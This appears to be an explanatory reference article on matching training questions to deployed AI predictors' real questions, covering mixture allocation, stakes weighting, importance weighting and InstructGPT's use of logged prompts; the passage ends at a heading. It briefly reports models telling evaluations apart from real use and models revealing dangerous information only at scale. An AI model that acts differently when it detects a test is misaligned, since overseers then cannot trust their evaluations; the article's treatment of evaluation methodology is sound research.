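# Matching training questions to the questions that deployed AI predictors receive

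## Training questions and real questions

A question-answering predictor is a trained model that takes a question, often with some context, and returns an answer or a probability. Examples include a chatbot that explains a tax form and a forecasting model that returns 0.3 when someone asks whether a bill will pass by June. Developers train such a model on one collection of questions, but people ask it different ones after release. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. Because of it, a model's average score can look excellent even when the model answers some rare and important kind of question poorly.

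*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a query to a predictor that returns probabilities as a pair (x, y), where x is the context and y is a statement that is either true or false. The predictor is a function Q that assigns every query a number Q(y | x) between 0 and 1. If x is a list of symptoms and y is "the patient has appendicitis", then Q(y | x) is the probability of appendicitis given those symptoms. The function keeps no record of earlier queries, so the order of queries doesn't affect the answers.

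A giant lookup table with a separate entry for every query could meet this definition. A neural network instead uses one set of parameters to produce all its answers, so an adjustment that improves one answer also changes others. Often those changes are improvements too, which is why a network can answer questions that never appeared in its training. But training on one kind of question can also worsen the network's answers to another kind.

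*OneFlowSBI* (Nautival, Ju and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a setting where the researchers could check the answers. Scientists often have a simulator of some system, such as populations of predators and prey, and want to know which birth and death rates would explain given counts of animals, or which counts to expect from given rates. They usually train one network per kind of question. Nautival and colleagues trained a single network on all of them, fixing in advance how often each kind would appear, and compared it with specialist networks of the same design, each trained on only one kind. The shared network came close to the specialist at inferring rates from counts. It fell behind at predicting counts from rates, the hardest task, which took up 20% of its training and all of the specialist's. Accuracy on these two main tasks was highest when the researchers dropped one family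 of questions from training, those with random combinations of known and unknown quantities. However, their mathematical guarantee covers only kinds of question with a non-zero share of training, so it no longer applied to the dropped family.

Language models show the same competition, but one type of question can help another that hurts it in return. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, used a model to generate eight types of question from 110 research papers on motor control, then gave existing language models further training on 6,000 examples split equally among some of the types. They always withheld the type they were scoring, so the score measured only what carried over from the others. Swapping in critiques of research methods for an average type lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions, which chain several facts together, by 9 to 12 percentage points. On a model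 with 32 billion parameters, swapping in definitions raised multi-hop accuracy by 5.3 points, while adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Training that model on all seven other types raised its multi-hop accuracy from 20% to 22%, while training it on only four of them raised it to 34%. So a developer can't assume that a broader set of training questions is better.

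### Two distributions

If all possible questions are sorted into kinds k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the training distribution, π, gives the share $\pi_k$ of training questions that are of kind k. The deployment distribution, λ, gives the share $\lambda_k$ of that kind among the questions users ask the deployed predictor. Developers choose π but have much less control over λ, which depends on who the users are and what the product offers. λ also changes over time. For example, the multimedia share of ChatGPT messages rose to 7.8% after ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

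Training also needs a measure of how bad an answer is. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, defines the loss on a single example as the amount of damage that follows when the system gives one answer and the situation required another. Training pushes the average of this number down, and the average runs over the training questions:

$$J(Q)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\ell_k(Q)$$

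Here $\ell_k(Q)$ is the predictor's average loss on questions of kind k. Bengio and colleagues write their training objective in essentially this form. What users experience is a different average, with $\lambda_k$ in place of $\pi_k$, and the gap between the two is

$$\sum_k (\lambda_k-\pi_k)\,\ell_k(Q).$$

The gap is zero when the shares agree or when the predictor does equally well on every kind of question, so a mismatch does harm only if the predictor has learned some kinds less well than others. A kind with $\pi_k=0$ adds nothing to $J$, however bad the answers to it are.

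When a predictor returns probabilities, developers also care about its calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated predictor gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Nautival and colleagues checked 1,000 test cases on each of ten benchmark tasks and found that their network's estimates of hidden quantities were close to calibrated on eight tasks and overconfident on two. Calibration is also an average over test cases, so it depends on which cases are in the test.

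### Where training questions come from

Developers often reuse logged questions, which are recorded from real use of a system, as training data, as Seegmiller and Preum (2026) note in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. Logs are the best evidence about λ because they preserve the wording, length and relative frequency of what people ask. A study of testing, rather than training, gives some idea of their value. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI replayed logged ChatGPT conversations with a new model to forecast its misbehavior. Among 13 kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed substantially after release, the replay predicted the direction of change for 12, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted it for 7. But the logs covered only part of ChatGPT's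 use, because the team excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who had not agreed to share their data. OpenAI also estimates, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), that the method can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Something that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Before a first release there are no logs, so a developer has to borrow them from an older product or a public collection.

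Scenario-written questions fill some of these gaps. People write them, or have them written to a specification, for a situation they expect or fear, such as a user describing an overdose. These questions can exist before release and can cover an emergency that no user has yet raised. OpenAI rates such targeted tests above replayed logs for severe but rare risks. However, five hundred written questions about overdoses don't show how many users will ask one, or in what words. Writers also tend to return to dangers they already know. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The harmful requests occupied a narrow region, measurably apart from ordinary use, and the two collections were about as far from each other as from the real queries. This evidence is limited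 because the real queries represent ordinary users. The comparison doesn't show how closely the collections resemble requests from real attackers, which matters more for a safety test.

Synthetic questions are generated by a model, usually from a document, a list of topics or a few examples. They cost almost nothing, and a developer can produce them before release for every page of a manual. The document determines what they are about but contains little information about who will ask or why. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares generated and real questions at a university. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and drew on 165 source pages, while real students' questions averaged 6.8 words and drew on 53. Generating more questions mostly spread them over more pages and added few new kinds of request. Models can often distinguish synthetic questions from real ones. When OpenAI had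 GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, it labeled as tests 5.4% of real traffic and almost 100% of the examples in standard test sets that were mostly synthetic. Some of those sets consist of coding tasks in a recognizable format, so the wording of the questions probably doesn't fully explain the result.

After release, a developer can compare written and synthetic questions with the logs of real questions and correct their proportions. This works well for common questions, but the logs hold few or no examples of rare ones, so the developer still has to guess for those.

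### What an average hides

Suppose a predictor answers 99% of common questions correctly, and these make up 99.9% of use. The other 0.1% are rare and dangerous, and it gets half of them right. Out of a million questions:

| Kind of question | Asked | Correct | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 999,000 | 99% | 9,990 |
| Rare and dangerous | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |

Overall accuracy is 0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.50 = 0.98951, or about 98.95%. If the developer raised accuracy on the dangerous questions from 50% to 100%, overall accuracy would be 0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.99001, a gain of only 0.05 percentage points, even though these questions matter most. Raising accuracy on the common questions from 99% to 99.05% would have the same effect.

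An ordinary test would probably miss the improvement. A random sample of 10,000 questions contains about ten dangerous ones, and sampling error typically shifts the overall score by about 0.1 points, twice the size of the gain. Checking calibration doesn't reveal the problem either. If the predictor gives every answer 98.95% confidence, it is almost perfectly calibrated over λ, even though it is wrong on half of the dangerous questions.

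The average treats all mistakes as equal. Novikov's definition of loss as damage leaves room for unequal ones, but a typical choice in practice is to count 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A stakes weight corrects for this by specifying how much harm a wrong answer to one kind of question does relative to others. If common questions have a weight of 1 and dangerous ones a weight of 1,000, the 500 dangerous mistakes account for 500,000 units of damage, or 98% of the total, and all the other mistakes account for 9,990. The figure of 1,000 is invented, and people will disagree about the right one, but the dangerous mistakes account for more than half of the damage at any weight above about 20. A wrong drug dose is surely more than 20 times as bad as a wrong release date for a film.

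Matching π to λ exactly doesn't solve this, because the dangerous questions still get only 0.1% of training, in proportion to how often people ask them. The answers may still be good. If the training set has ten million questions, 0.1% is 10,000 examples, which may be plenty, and practice on common questions may carry over to the dangerous ones. Siboni and Rostami's results are a reason not to count on that without measuring it. If the answers are bad, the developer can raise the share of dangerous questions or multiply their loss by a stakes weight, and either way has to decide how to divide a limited training budget. Neither remedy works if the collection has no dangerous questions to sample or weight, which can easily happen when a developer relies on logs alone.

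Rare failures matter more at scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model may give only safe responses in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Over a billion questions, the predictor in the example gives half a million wrong answers to dangerous questions. Formal guarantees can also fail to cover rare queries. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough training, their predictor will seldom be overconfident on queries drawn from λ, but they concede that after any finite amount of training it may still be overconfident on queries that are rare under λ.

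When a developer reports having trained on realistic questions, readers need to know whether the training questions matched real ones in topic, wording and frequency, or only in some of these. They also need to know what improved, and whether the developer measured it on real questions or on more questions from the training source. Finally, they need to know which questions the developer left out, whether for privacy, for technical reasons or because nobody had asked them yet, and how much harm a wrong answer to those could do.

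## How to divide a limited training budget between common and rare questions

Even when a developer knows exactly which questions people will ask, it is usually not best to train on the same mixture, with 5% of training going to a kind of question that makes up 5% of use. Rare questions should get less than their share when the training budget is very small and more than their share when it is large. Novikov shows this with a model simple enough to solve exactly.

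### Novikov's model

The developer can afford D training examples and draws each one independently, picking kind k with probability $\pi_k$. Novikov assumes that the predictor masters a kind of question as soon as it sees one example, and that it never forgets. A single example belongs to some other kind with probability $1-\pi_k$, so all D examples miss kind k with probability $(1-\pi_k)^D$. Otherwise the predictor masters it. Since a fraction $\lambda_k$ of users' questions are of kind k, the expected share of their questions that the predictor has mastered is

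$$L=\sum_k \lambda_k\left[1-(1-\pi_k)^D\right].$$

To find the best π, consider moving a tiny share ε of training from kind j to kind k. The score changes by about

$$\varepsilon D\left[\lambda_k(1-\pi_k)^{D-1}-\lambda_j(1-\pi_j)^{D-1}\right].$$

If the bracket is positive, the developer should make the move, and if it is negative, the opposite one. At the best split no move helps, so $\lambda_k(1-\pi_k)^{D-1}$ has the same value for every kind that gets any training. Only one split satisfies this, because each extra bit of training on a kind helps less than the bit before. Solving for $\pi_k$, and requiring the shares of all K kinds to add up to 1, gives

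$$\pi_k^*=1-\frac{(K-1)\,\lambda_k^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j \lambda_j^{-\alpha}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{D-1}.$$

The result can be negative for a rare kind of question, which means that even the first bit of training on it helps less than the same training elsewhere. The developer then gives that kind no training and solves again for the others.

Novikov's example has four kinds of question, with λ = (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). Novikov gives only the numbers, but they could describe a pharmacy's chatbot that gets 50% of its questions about opening hours, 30% about prices, 15% about refills and 5% about drugs that are dangerous to combine. If D = 5, then α = 1/4, and the values of $\lambda_k^{-1/4}$ are 1.189, 1.351, 1.607 and 2.115, which add up to 6.262. For drug combinations the formula gives 1 − 3 × 2.115 / 6.262 = −0.013, so that kind gets no training budget. The other three values add up to 4.147,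 and solving again with K = 3 gives budget shares of 0.427 for opening hours, 0.348 for prices and 0.225 for refills.

The table shows the best split for four budgets. The last three columns compare its score with those from copying λ and from giving every kind an equal share.

| D | Hours (λ = 0.50) | Prices (0.30) | Refills (0.15) | Drug combinations (0.05) | Score, best split | Score, copying λ | Score, equal shares |
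|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.613 | 0.575 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 0.427 | 0.348 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.842 | 0.829 | 0.763 |
| 10 | 0.332 | 0.293 | 0.237 | 0.138 | 0.960 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| 20 | 0.289 | 0.270 | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.997 |

As the budget grows, the best split approaches equal shares whatever λ is, and with 20 examples it is already close. Copying λ beats equal shares up to D = 8 but does worse from D = 9 on because of the rare questions. When the developer copies λ, 20 examples contain on average one question about drug combinations, and 36% of the time they contain none. These questions account for three quarters of the gap between copying's score at D = 20 and a perfect score.

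Novikov points out that dropping rare kinds of question contradicts the common practice of giving every kind at least a few examples. It also contradicts coverage floors, which reserve a minimum share of training for a chosen kind of question however rarely people ask it. Novikov also warns that the result may be a degenerate model with no control over how many rare cases it misses. The neglect could get worse if users stop asking questions that get bad answers and the developer retrains on the new logs.

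In this example, though, dropping the rarest kind of question makes sense only for very small budgets. At D = 5, drug combinations fall just short of getting any training. At D = 6 they get 4.2% of training, a little under their share of use, and at D = 10 they get 13.8%, nearly three times that share.

The best split depends on the number of examples per kind of question, which is five here with a budget of 20. Real training sets have millions of examples, but whether equal shares are right for them depends on how finely the developer divides the questions. Treating all drug combinations as one kind implies that one example is enough to master the subject, which is absurd. If every pair of drugs is its own kind, there may be more kinds than examples, and the formula gives the rarest pairs nothing.

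### Adding stakes

Novikov's score counts a missed question about drug combinations the same as a missed question about opening hours. The extension that follows is this reference's own and not Novikov's. Multiply each $\lambda_k$ by a stakes weight $s_k$, and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1 again:

$$\tilde\lambda_k=\frac{s_k\lambda_k}{\sum_j s_j\lambda_j}.$$

The derivation goes through unchanged with $\tilde\lambda$ in place of λ. Suppose a mistake about drug combinations is 20 times as bad as any other. The products are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 1.00, and dividing by their total of 1.95 gives $\tilde\lambda$ = (0.256, 0.154, 0.077, 0.513). At D = 5, the best split changes like this:

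| Kind of question | Share without stakes | Chance of mastering | Share with stakes | Chance of mastering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 0.427 | 94% | 0.307 | 84% |
| Prices | 0.348 | 88% | 0.212 | 70% |
| Refills | 0.225 | 72% | 0.063 | 28% |
| Drug combinations | 0 | 0% | 0.417 | 93% |

Raising the share of drug combinations in training from zero to about 42% lowers the ordinary score from 0.842 to 0.718, so a developer who compared the two predictors by average accuracy would choose the one that has learned nothing about dangerous combinations.

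The division of the budget is not very sensitive to the exact weight. At D = 5 the weight enters the formula through a fourth root, so raising it from 5 to 100 increases drug combinations' share of training from 24% to 58%. Any weight above about 1.08 gives them some training. At D = 2 the weight has to exceed 3.75 to give them any, and a weight of 20 gives them two thirds of the budget.

Stakes matter less as the training budget grows. At D = 20, the same weight of 20 raises the share of drug combinations only from 0.198 to 0.287, because the predictor will probably learn everything anyway. This conclusion assumes that one example is enough.

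### What the model leaves out

Novikov acknowledges the model's main weakness, which is that it leaves out transfer between skills, interference and generalization. It treats each kind of question as either mastered or not, and learning one has no effect on the others. Siboni and Rostami's experiments showed that real predictors don't work like this. If general pharmacology carries over to drug combinations, leaving questions about combinations out of training would do less harm than the formula implies.

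How much less depends on how specialized the rare questions are. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) assumes that domains of text, such as code and mathematics, share their most frequent skills (grammar, basic logic, arithmetic) and differ in their rare ones. Changing the training mixture then has little effect on the shared skills, which the model practices on any text, and mainly affects the rare ones. If this is right, Novikov's assumption of no transfer is poor for common questions but a decent approximation for the specialized ones where the choice of π matters most.

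Dai and Zheng also tested their equations on simulated data that broke the assumption, with domains sharing up to 40% of their rare skills. The equations still fitted the simulated losses about as well. That is reassuring about the equations, but a simulation can't measure how much rare skills overlap in real text.

Dai and Zheng give another reason why rare skills go unlearned, which Novikov's model leaves out. A network of a given size can hold only so many skills, and it learns the frequent ones before the rare ones. Specialized skills from different domains therefore compete for space, and raising one domain's share of training gives its skills more of it. Novikov's conclusion that a large enough budget covers everything holds only if the network has room. For a small network, the choice between common and rare questions remains even with unlimited data.

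Evidence from language models also weighs against the assumption that one example is enough. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that, across languages, models are more likely to recall facts that appear more often in the training text. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), which trained models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested them along the way, notes that a model may answer a question correctly at one point in training and wrongly later. It therefore measures learning as a curve showing how recall changes with the number of times the model has seen a fact. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts models learned and forgot, and concluded that frequency alone doesn't determine either, partly because it also matters when in training a fact first appears.

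Novikov suggests extending the model to include repetition and forgetting. If a kind of question needs several examples, the chance of mastering it becomes the chance of drawing at least that many. A very small share of training is then almost useless, since it will rarely produce enough examples, so the argument against spreading training thinly becomes stronger. The mathematics also gets harder, because the first bits of training on a kind no longer help the most, and there may be several splits that no small change can improve. With forgetting, according to Novikov, rare kinds need regular repetition, and dropping them is no longer the best choice. Real AI models need repetition and also forget, so the mathematical model doesn't settle how to treat very rare questions.

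A different assumption about learning removes the cutoff. *Representation Matters* (2021) studies how to divide training data between groups of people, using a model in which error on a group falls gradually as its number of examples grows. When the groups are equally hard to learn, the split with the lowest error over the whole population gives minority groups more than their population share. For example, if the error on each kind of question is proportional to one over its number of examples, minimizing $\sum_k \lambda_k/(\pi_k D)$ makes $\pi_k$ proportional to the square root of $\lambda_k$. For the pharmacy, that gives shares of 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12 at every budget, and drug combinations get more than twice their share of use.

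The two models disagree because they treat a kind of question with no training examples differently. In Novikov's model, a predictor that ignores drug combinations gets at most the 5% of questions that concern them wrong as a result. In the gradual model, the error grows without limit as the number of examples approaches zero, so every kind needs some examples. Neither quite fits a language model, which starts with some knowledge of most subjects and can't do worse than get every question wrong. A developer can decide whether a particular kind of question needs its own examples by measuring how well the predictor answers it before any specific training, and how fast it improves with the first few hundred examples.

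Whichever model is more accurate, training on text at its natural frequencies leaves language models weak on rare knowledge. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note that language models learn from web text in which most pieces of knowledge appear only rarely. They report that failures on rare, specialized and cultural knowledge have persisted even as larger models improved on average.

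### When mismatched training wins

Novikov's model is one of several in which the best training mixture differs from the mixture in use, and some of the others allow for transfer. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives a formula for the error of kernel regression when the training and test distributions differ. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, so every example affects many predictions. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression under certain conditions.

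Canatar and colleagues used their formula to find the best training distribution for telling handwritten 8s from 9s with 30 examples, when every image was equally likely to appear in the test. It favored typical-looking digits over odd ones and produced a lower error than training on the test distribution. For larger budgets, the best distribution was flatter. A distribution that was best for a small budget could do worse than the test distribution when used with a larger one.

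A second application reproduces Novikov's cutoff in a different way. The quantity to predict depended on 60 features of the input, but 40 of them carried nearly all the signal. With fewer than 60 examples, training on inputs that varied only in those 40 worked better. But a predictor trained this way never learned the other 20, so some error remained no matter how much data it received.

Canatar and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the exact test distribution, which a developer may not know during training. For a question-answering predictor, that distribution is λ, and developers can only guess it before release. A training mixture tuned closely to a wrong guess can be worse than an untuned one.

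Later work found the same dependence on budget for in-context learning, where a model works out a new task from examples in its prompt. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) solved a simplified version mathematically in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. When training included few distinct tasks, the model did better if those tasks were more concentrated on the dominant patterns than the test tasks were. This advantage shrank as the number of distinct tasks grew, and too much concentration increased the error.

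Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that training on more extreme, unusual tasks made models better at recognizing which task they faced when test tasks differed from training tasks, but worse at new tasks when training data were scarce. So a developer who expects λ to change has a reason, apart from stakes, to include unusual questions.

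Training data that emphasize the neglected parts of a problem can improve a model more per example than data from the target itself. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) proves this for a regression model in which the data vary strongly in some directions and weakly in others. If the training samples put more weight on the weak directions than the target does, they produce a better model than the same number of samples from the target. If they put less weight there, the developer needs far more of them to do as well. Dai and Zheng cite earlier analysis by Medvedev and colleagues showing that mismatched proportions almost always improve test performance. That can't be true of every mismatch, but it suggests that copying the target's proportions exactly is seldom the best choice.

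The strongest evidence from language models comes from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained many small models on different mixtures of seven text sources, including Wikipedia, books and GitHub, and fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the mixture, the model's size and the amount of training. They then used it to choose mixtures for models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 150 billion tokens. When the target was the average loss over the seven sources, the formula's mixture achieved a lower loss than equal shares of each source, even though equal shares matched the target exactly.

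Shukor and colleagues also optimized a mixture for a small, high-quality collection of text that wasn't among the seven sources. The model trained on that mixture scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 30% for the model trained on equal shares and 25% for the one trained on the sources in proportion to their size. On a set of difficult science questions, however, the proportional mixture came out ahead by three points.

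This method measures transfer between sources, which Novikov's formula assumes is absent, and it took only about 10 to 20 trial mixtures to fit. Shukor and colleagues also note that a developer can give some targets more weight than others, which would allow weighting by stakes. But every source had a share of at least 0.1 in the trial mixtures, so they can't show whether dropping a source is ever better.

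The results also cast doubt on how much the best mixture depends on the budget. Shukor and colleagues compared two formulas, one in which the best mixture changes with scale and a simpler one in which it stays the same. The two led to similarly good mixtures, at least over the scales tested. Novikov's sharp swing from concentration to equal shares may therefore come partly from the assumption that one example is enough. Another possible explanation is that broad sources like books and code each contain too many skills for the swing to show up.

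### Weighting the loss

All of this supposes that the developer can choose the training examples. Often the collection already exists, and the developer can only change how much each example counts. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each example of kind k by $\lambda_k/\pi_k$. Averaged over the training distribution, the π's cancel:

$$\sum_k \pi_k\,\frac{\lambda_k}{\pi_k}\,\ell_k=\sum_k \lambda_k\,\ell_k.$$

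The developer trains on π but weights each question by λ/π, so that training minimizes the average loss over λ. If the pharmacy's training set has equal shares of the four question types, a question about opening hours gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.25 = 2, and one about drug combinations gets 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. Multiplying by a stakes weight of 20 raises the weight of the drug combination question to 4.

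Choosing examples and weighting them can also work together. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) recommends shrinking the training set by keeping equal numbers of examples with and without the rare event, as far as there are enough, and weighting each one by the number of original examples it represents. This keeps plenty of examples of the rare event, and the weights restore its true frequency so that the forecasts don't exaggerate the risk.

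In theory, giving a kind of question ten times the weight has the same effect as including ten times as many examples, but in large neural networks the weight may have no effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, using 5,000 images of each and weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favor of cats to 256 to 1 in favor of dogs. The weights strongly influenced how many test images the networks labeled as dogs early in training, but this effect mostly disappeared after enough passes through the data. Networks trained with different weights agreed on the test images about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

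Example weights affect small models because a model too simple to fit all its training examples has to get some wrong, and the weights determine which. A large network can get every training example right, so there is nothing to trade off. In theory, a simpler, linear network trained for long enough settles on the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. That boundary depends on where the examples are, not on how much each one counts. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a common penalty on large parameter values, restored some of the weights' effect. But the strength of the penalty then partly determines how much the weights matter, and people usually choose that strength for other reasons.

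Removing examples had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton cut the number of images in one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. A developer worried about rare questions would probably do better to write or collect new ones. By the same theory, repeating ten existing overdose questions a hundred times each may achieve no more than weighting them by a hundred.

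Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later formally explained why the effect of weighting fades, in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), which studies retraining only a network's last layer, summarizes the evidence as showing that weighting affects larger models less than smaller ones.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits from each other by step 40, and the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had learned all four about equally well by step 70. In their mathematical model, training ends at the same point with or without weights, but the unweighted network takes much longer to learn the rare classes. Weights therefore change how soon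 a large network learns rare cases, which matters a great deal if training stops early.

Most language-model training does stop early in this sense. Shukor and colleagues note that pretraining typically doesn't repeat its data, so the model has little chance to fit every example perfectly, and *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, still counts reweighting among the most prominent tools for shaping training data. Further training on a few thousand questions is riskier, because developers often go through such a small set several times. Byrd and Lipton tested this with BERT, an early language model, on a paraphrase task. Developers usually stop after three or four passes, but with the more extreme weights the results took more than 100 passes to settle. At the usual stopping point the weights still had an effect, but its size depended on exactly when training stopped. A developer who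 relies on stakes weights should check accuracy on the rare questions directly, because the weight alone doesn't show how much protection they got.

### Reusing answers in human judgment

People also seem to reuse work from one question when they answer another. *Amortized Hypothesis Generation* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2017) describes a trade-off that also applies to trained predictors. A reasoner that assumes nothing about which questions will come has to work out every answer from scratch. One that reuses earlier work saves effort, but its answers are somewhat biased by the questions that came before.

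In their first experiment, 84 people recruited online imagined that a friend was looking at a photograph and had mentioned one object in it, such as a table. They had 20 seconds to estimate the probability that the photograph also contained an object beginning with C. Some saw only that plain question. Others saw a version that listed likely examples ("a chair, a computer, a curtain, or any other object beginning with C") or unlikely ones, such as a cow or a canoe. All three versions have the same correct answer, but compared with the plain question, people gave higher estimates after likely examples and lower estimates after unlikely ones.

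Everyone then answered an identically worded second question, about objects beginning with C or R. People who had seen the unlikely examples gave lower estimates on this question too. The likely examples did not significantly affect second answers on average, but people whose first answers had been raised more by those examples also tended to give higher second answers. The experiment varied only one earlier question, asked moments before the next. That is much less exposure than the months of practice on a particular mixture of questions that would correspond to π.

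A second experiment, with 80 people, tested what carries over from one question to the next. Participants had to remember a string of digits during either the earlier or the later question, which probably limited how many possibilities they could think of. Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that people reuse a summary of their earlier thinking, such as the probability they settled on, rather than the individual objects that had come to mind. An error in the first answer could therefore pass into the second without the person reconsidering the examples that caused it.

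## Training on logged prompts: InstructGPT and its successors

The formulas for dividing a training budget start from λ, which a developer can estimate from logs. OpenAI used logs for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions. GPT-3 had learned to continue internet text rather than follow instructions. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI collected the questions it used to correct this.

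### How OpenAI collected the questions

Customers used GPT-3 through an API, which let their software send requests to the model. They rarely sent it plain instructions, so at first OpenAI lacked the logs it needed and asked contractors to write prompts. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, and others combined an instruction with several worked examples. The rest were based on uses that people had described when they applied for access to the API. To protect the applicants, a separate contractor first rewrote their applications as vague, general tasks.

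OpenAI trained a first model on this material, released it for testing in early 2021 and began collecting the prompts people sent it. OpenAI used only prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, and not those from products customers had built on the API. Informed consent was easier to get in the Playground, where an alert warned users every time they switched to an InstructGPT model that OpenAI might train on their prompts.

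The team then removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most about 200 from each customer, and screened the training prompts for personally identifying information. It also split the training and test sets by customer, so that the model was never tested on prompts from a customer whose prompts it had trained on.

Cleaning changes the proportions. If a shop sends 50,000 prompts that all open with the same long instruction and end with different product names, while a student sends 30 unrelated questions, the shop may end up with one training prompt and the student with 30. This gives the model more variety, but it moves π away from λ and toward equal shares. By Novikov's formula, that is the right direction when the budget is large. The cap probably affected few people, since the average customer supplied only five or six prompts to each of the two largest training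 sets.

Training had three stages. Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several answers to each prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, InstructGPT practiced on more prompts, and training pushed it toward answers that the reward model scored highly. The stages drew on different sources:

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by contractors | Logged from customers |
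|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written answers | 12,725 | 89% | 11% |
| Learning to rank answers | 33,207 | 20% | 80% |
| Practicing against the rankings | 31,144 | 0% | 100% |

Across the three stages combined, about 77% of the prompts came from customers. The contractors' prompts in the first stage were also less varied than their share suggests, because OpenAI made several training prompts from one instruction by pairing it with different worked examples.

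The prompts that contractors wrote differed considerably from the logged customer prompts. In the first stage, the median contractor prompt was 324 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), while the median customer prompt was 67. Sensitive content appeared in 6.9% of the prompts for the second stage, which came mostly from customers, but in only 0.9% of those for the first. Contractors asked for a diverse set of tasks therefore seem to have written far fewer sensitive prompts than customers did. Writers asked specifically to cover emergencies would presumably have done better.

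Of the logged prompts, 45.6% asked the model to generate text such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% asked for brainstorming and 8.4% were chat. More than 96% were in English.

### What the comparison with FLAN and T0 shows

FLAN and T0 are collections of public language-processing tasks, such as classifying text, reworded as instructions. OpenAI trained one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Contractors then compared each model's answers with InstructGPT's on prompts from customers who had supplied no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, with a margin of error of about four points on each figure.

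Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. First, public collections favor tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while text generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is hard for such collections to match the variety of real requests. OpenAI also concluded in its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), that these collections did not fully represent how people use deployed models.

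The 78% and 79% can't be attributed to the questions alone, because InstructGPT also learned from human-written answers and had two extra stages of training. Comparing the FLAN and T0 models with a version of InstructGPT that had only the first stage removes the effect of the extra stages. That version beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time and the T0 model about 73%, with roughly one eightieth as many training examples, so most of the advantage was there before the extra stages. But contractors had written 89% of that version's prompts, so its success is little evidence for training on logged questions. It suggests that a small, varied set of instructions with careful answers works better than a large set of academic exercises.

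A clean test would hold the model, the method and the amount of data fixed and change only the source of the questions. Seegmiller and Preum later ran such experiments on logged prompts, and models trained on the matching prompts usually gave better answers.

OpenAI's comparison also measured average preference, which is a poor guide to performance on rare questions. Contractors recorded whether answers gave harmful advice or failed to discourage self-harm, among other things, but most of these problems were too rare on customers' prompts for the team to tell the models apart. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it accepted the false premise because few training prompts contained one, and they expected that deliberately collecting prompts the model handles badly would help a great deal.

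InstructGPT did better on some other rare kinds of question. It could often answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in other languages, although both made up a tiny part of this training. But training on what customers ask can also weaken skills that customers rarely use. InstructGPT became worse than GPT-3 at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in reduced these losses, but InstructGPT still did not fully catch up on all of the tests.

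### Open models and WildChat

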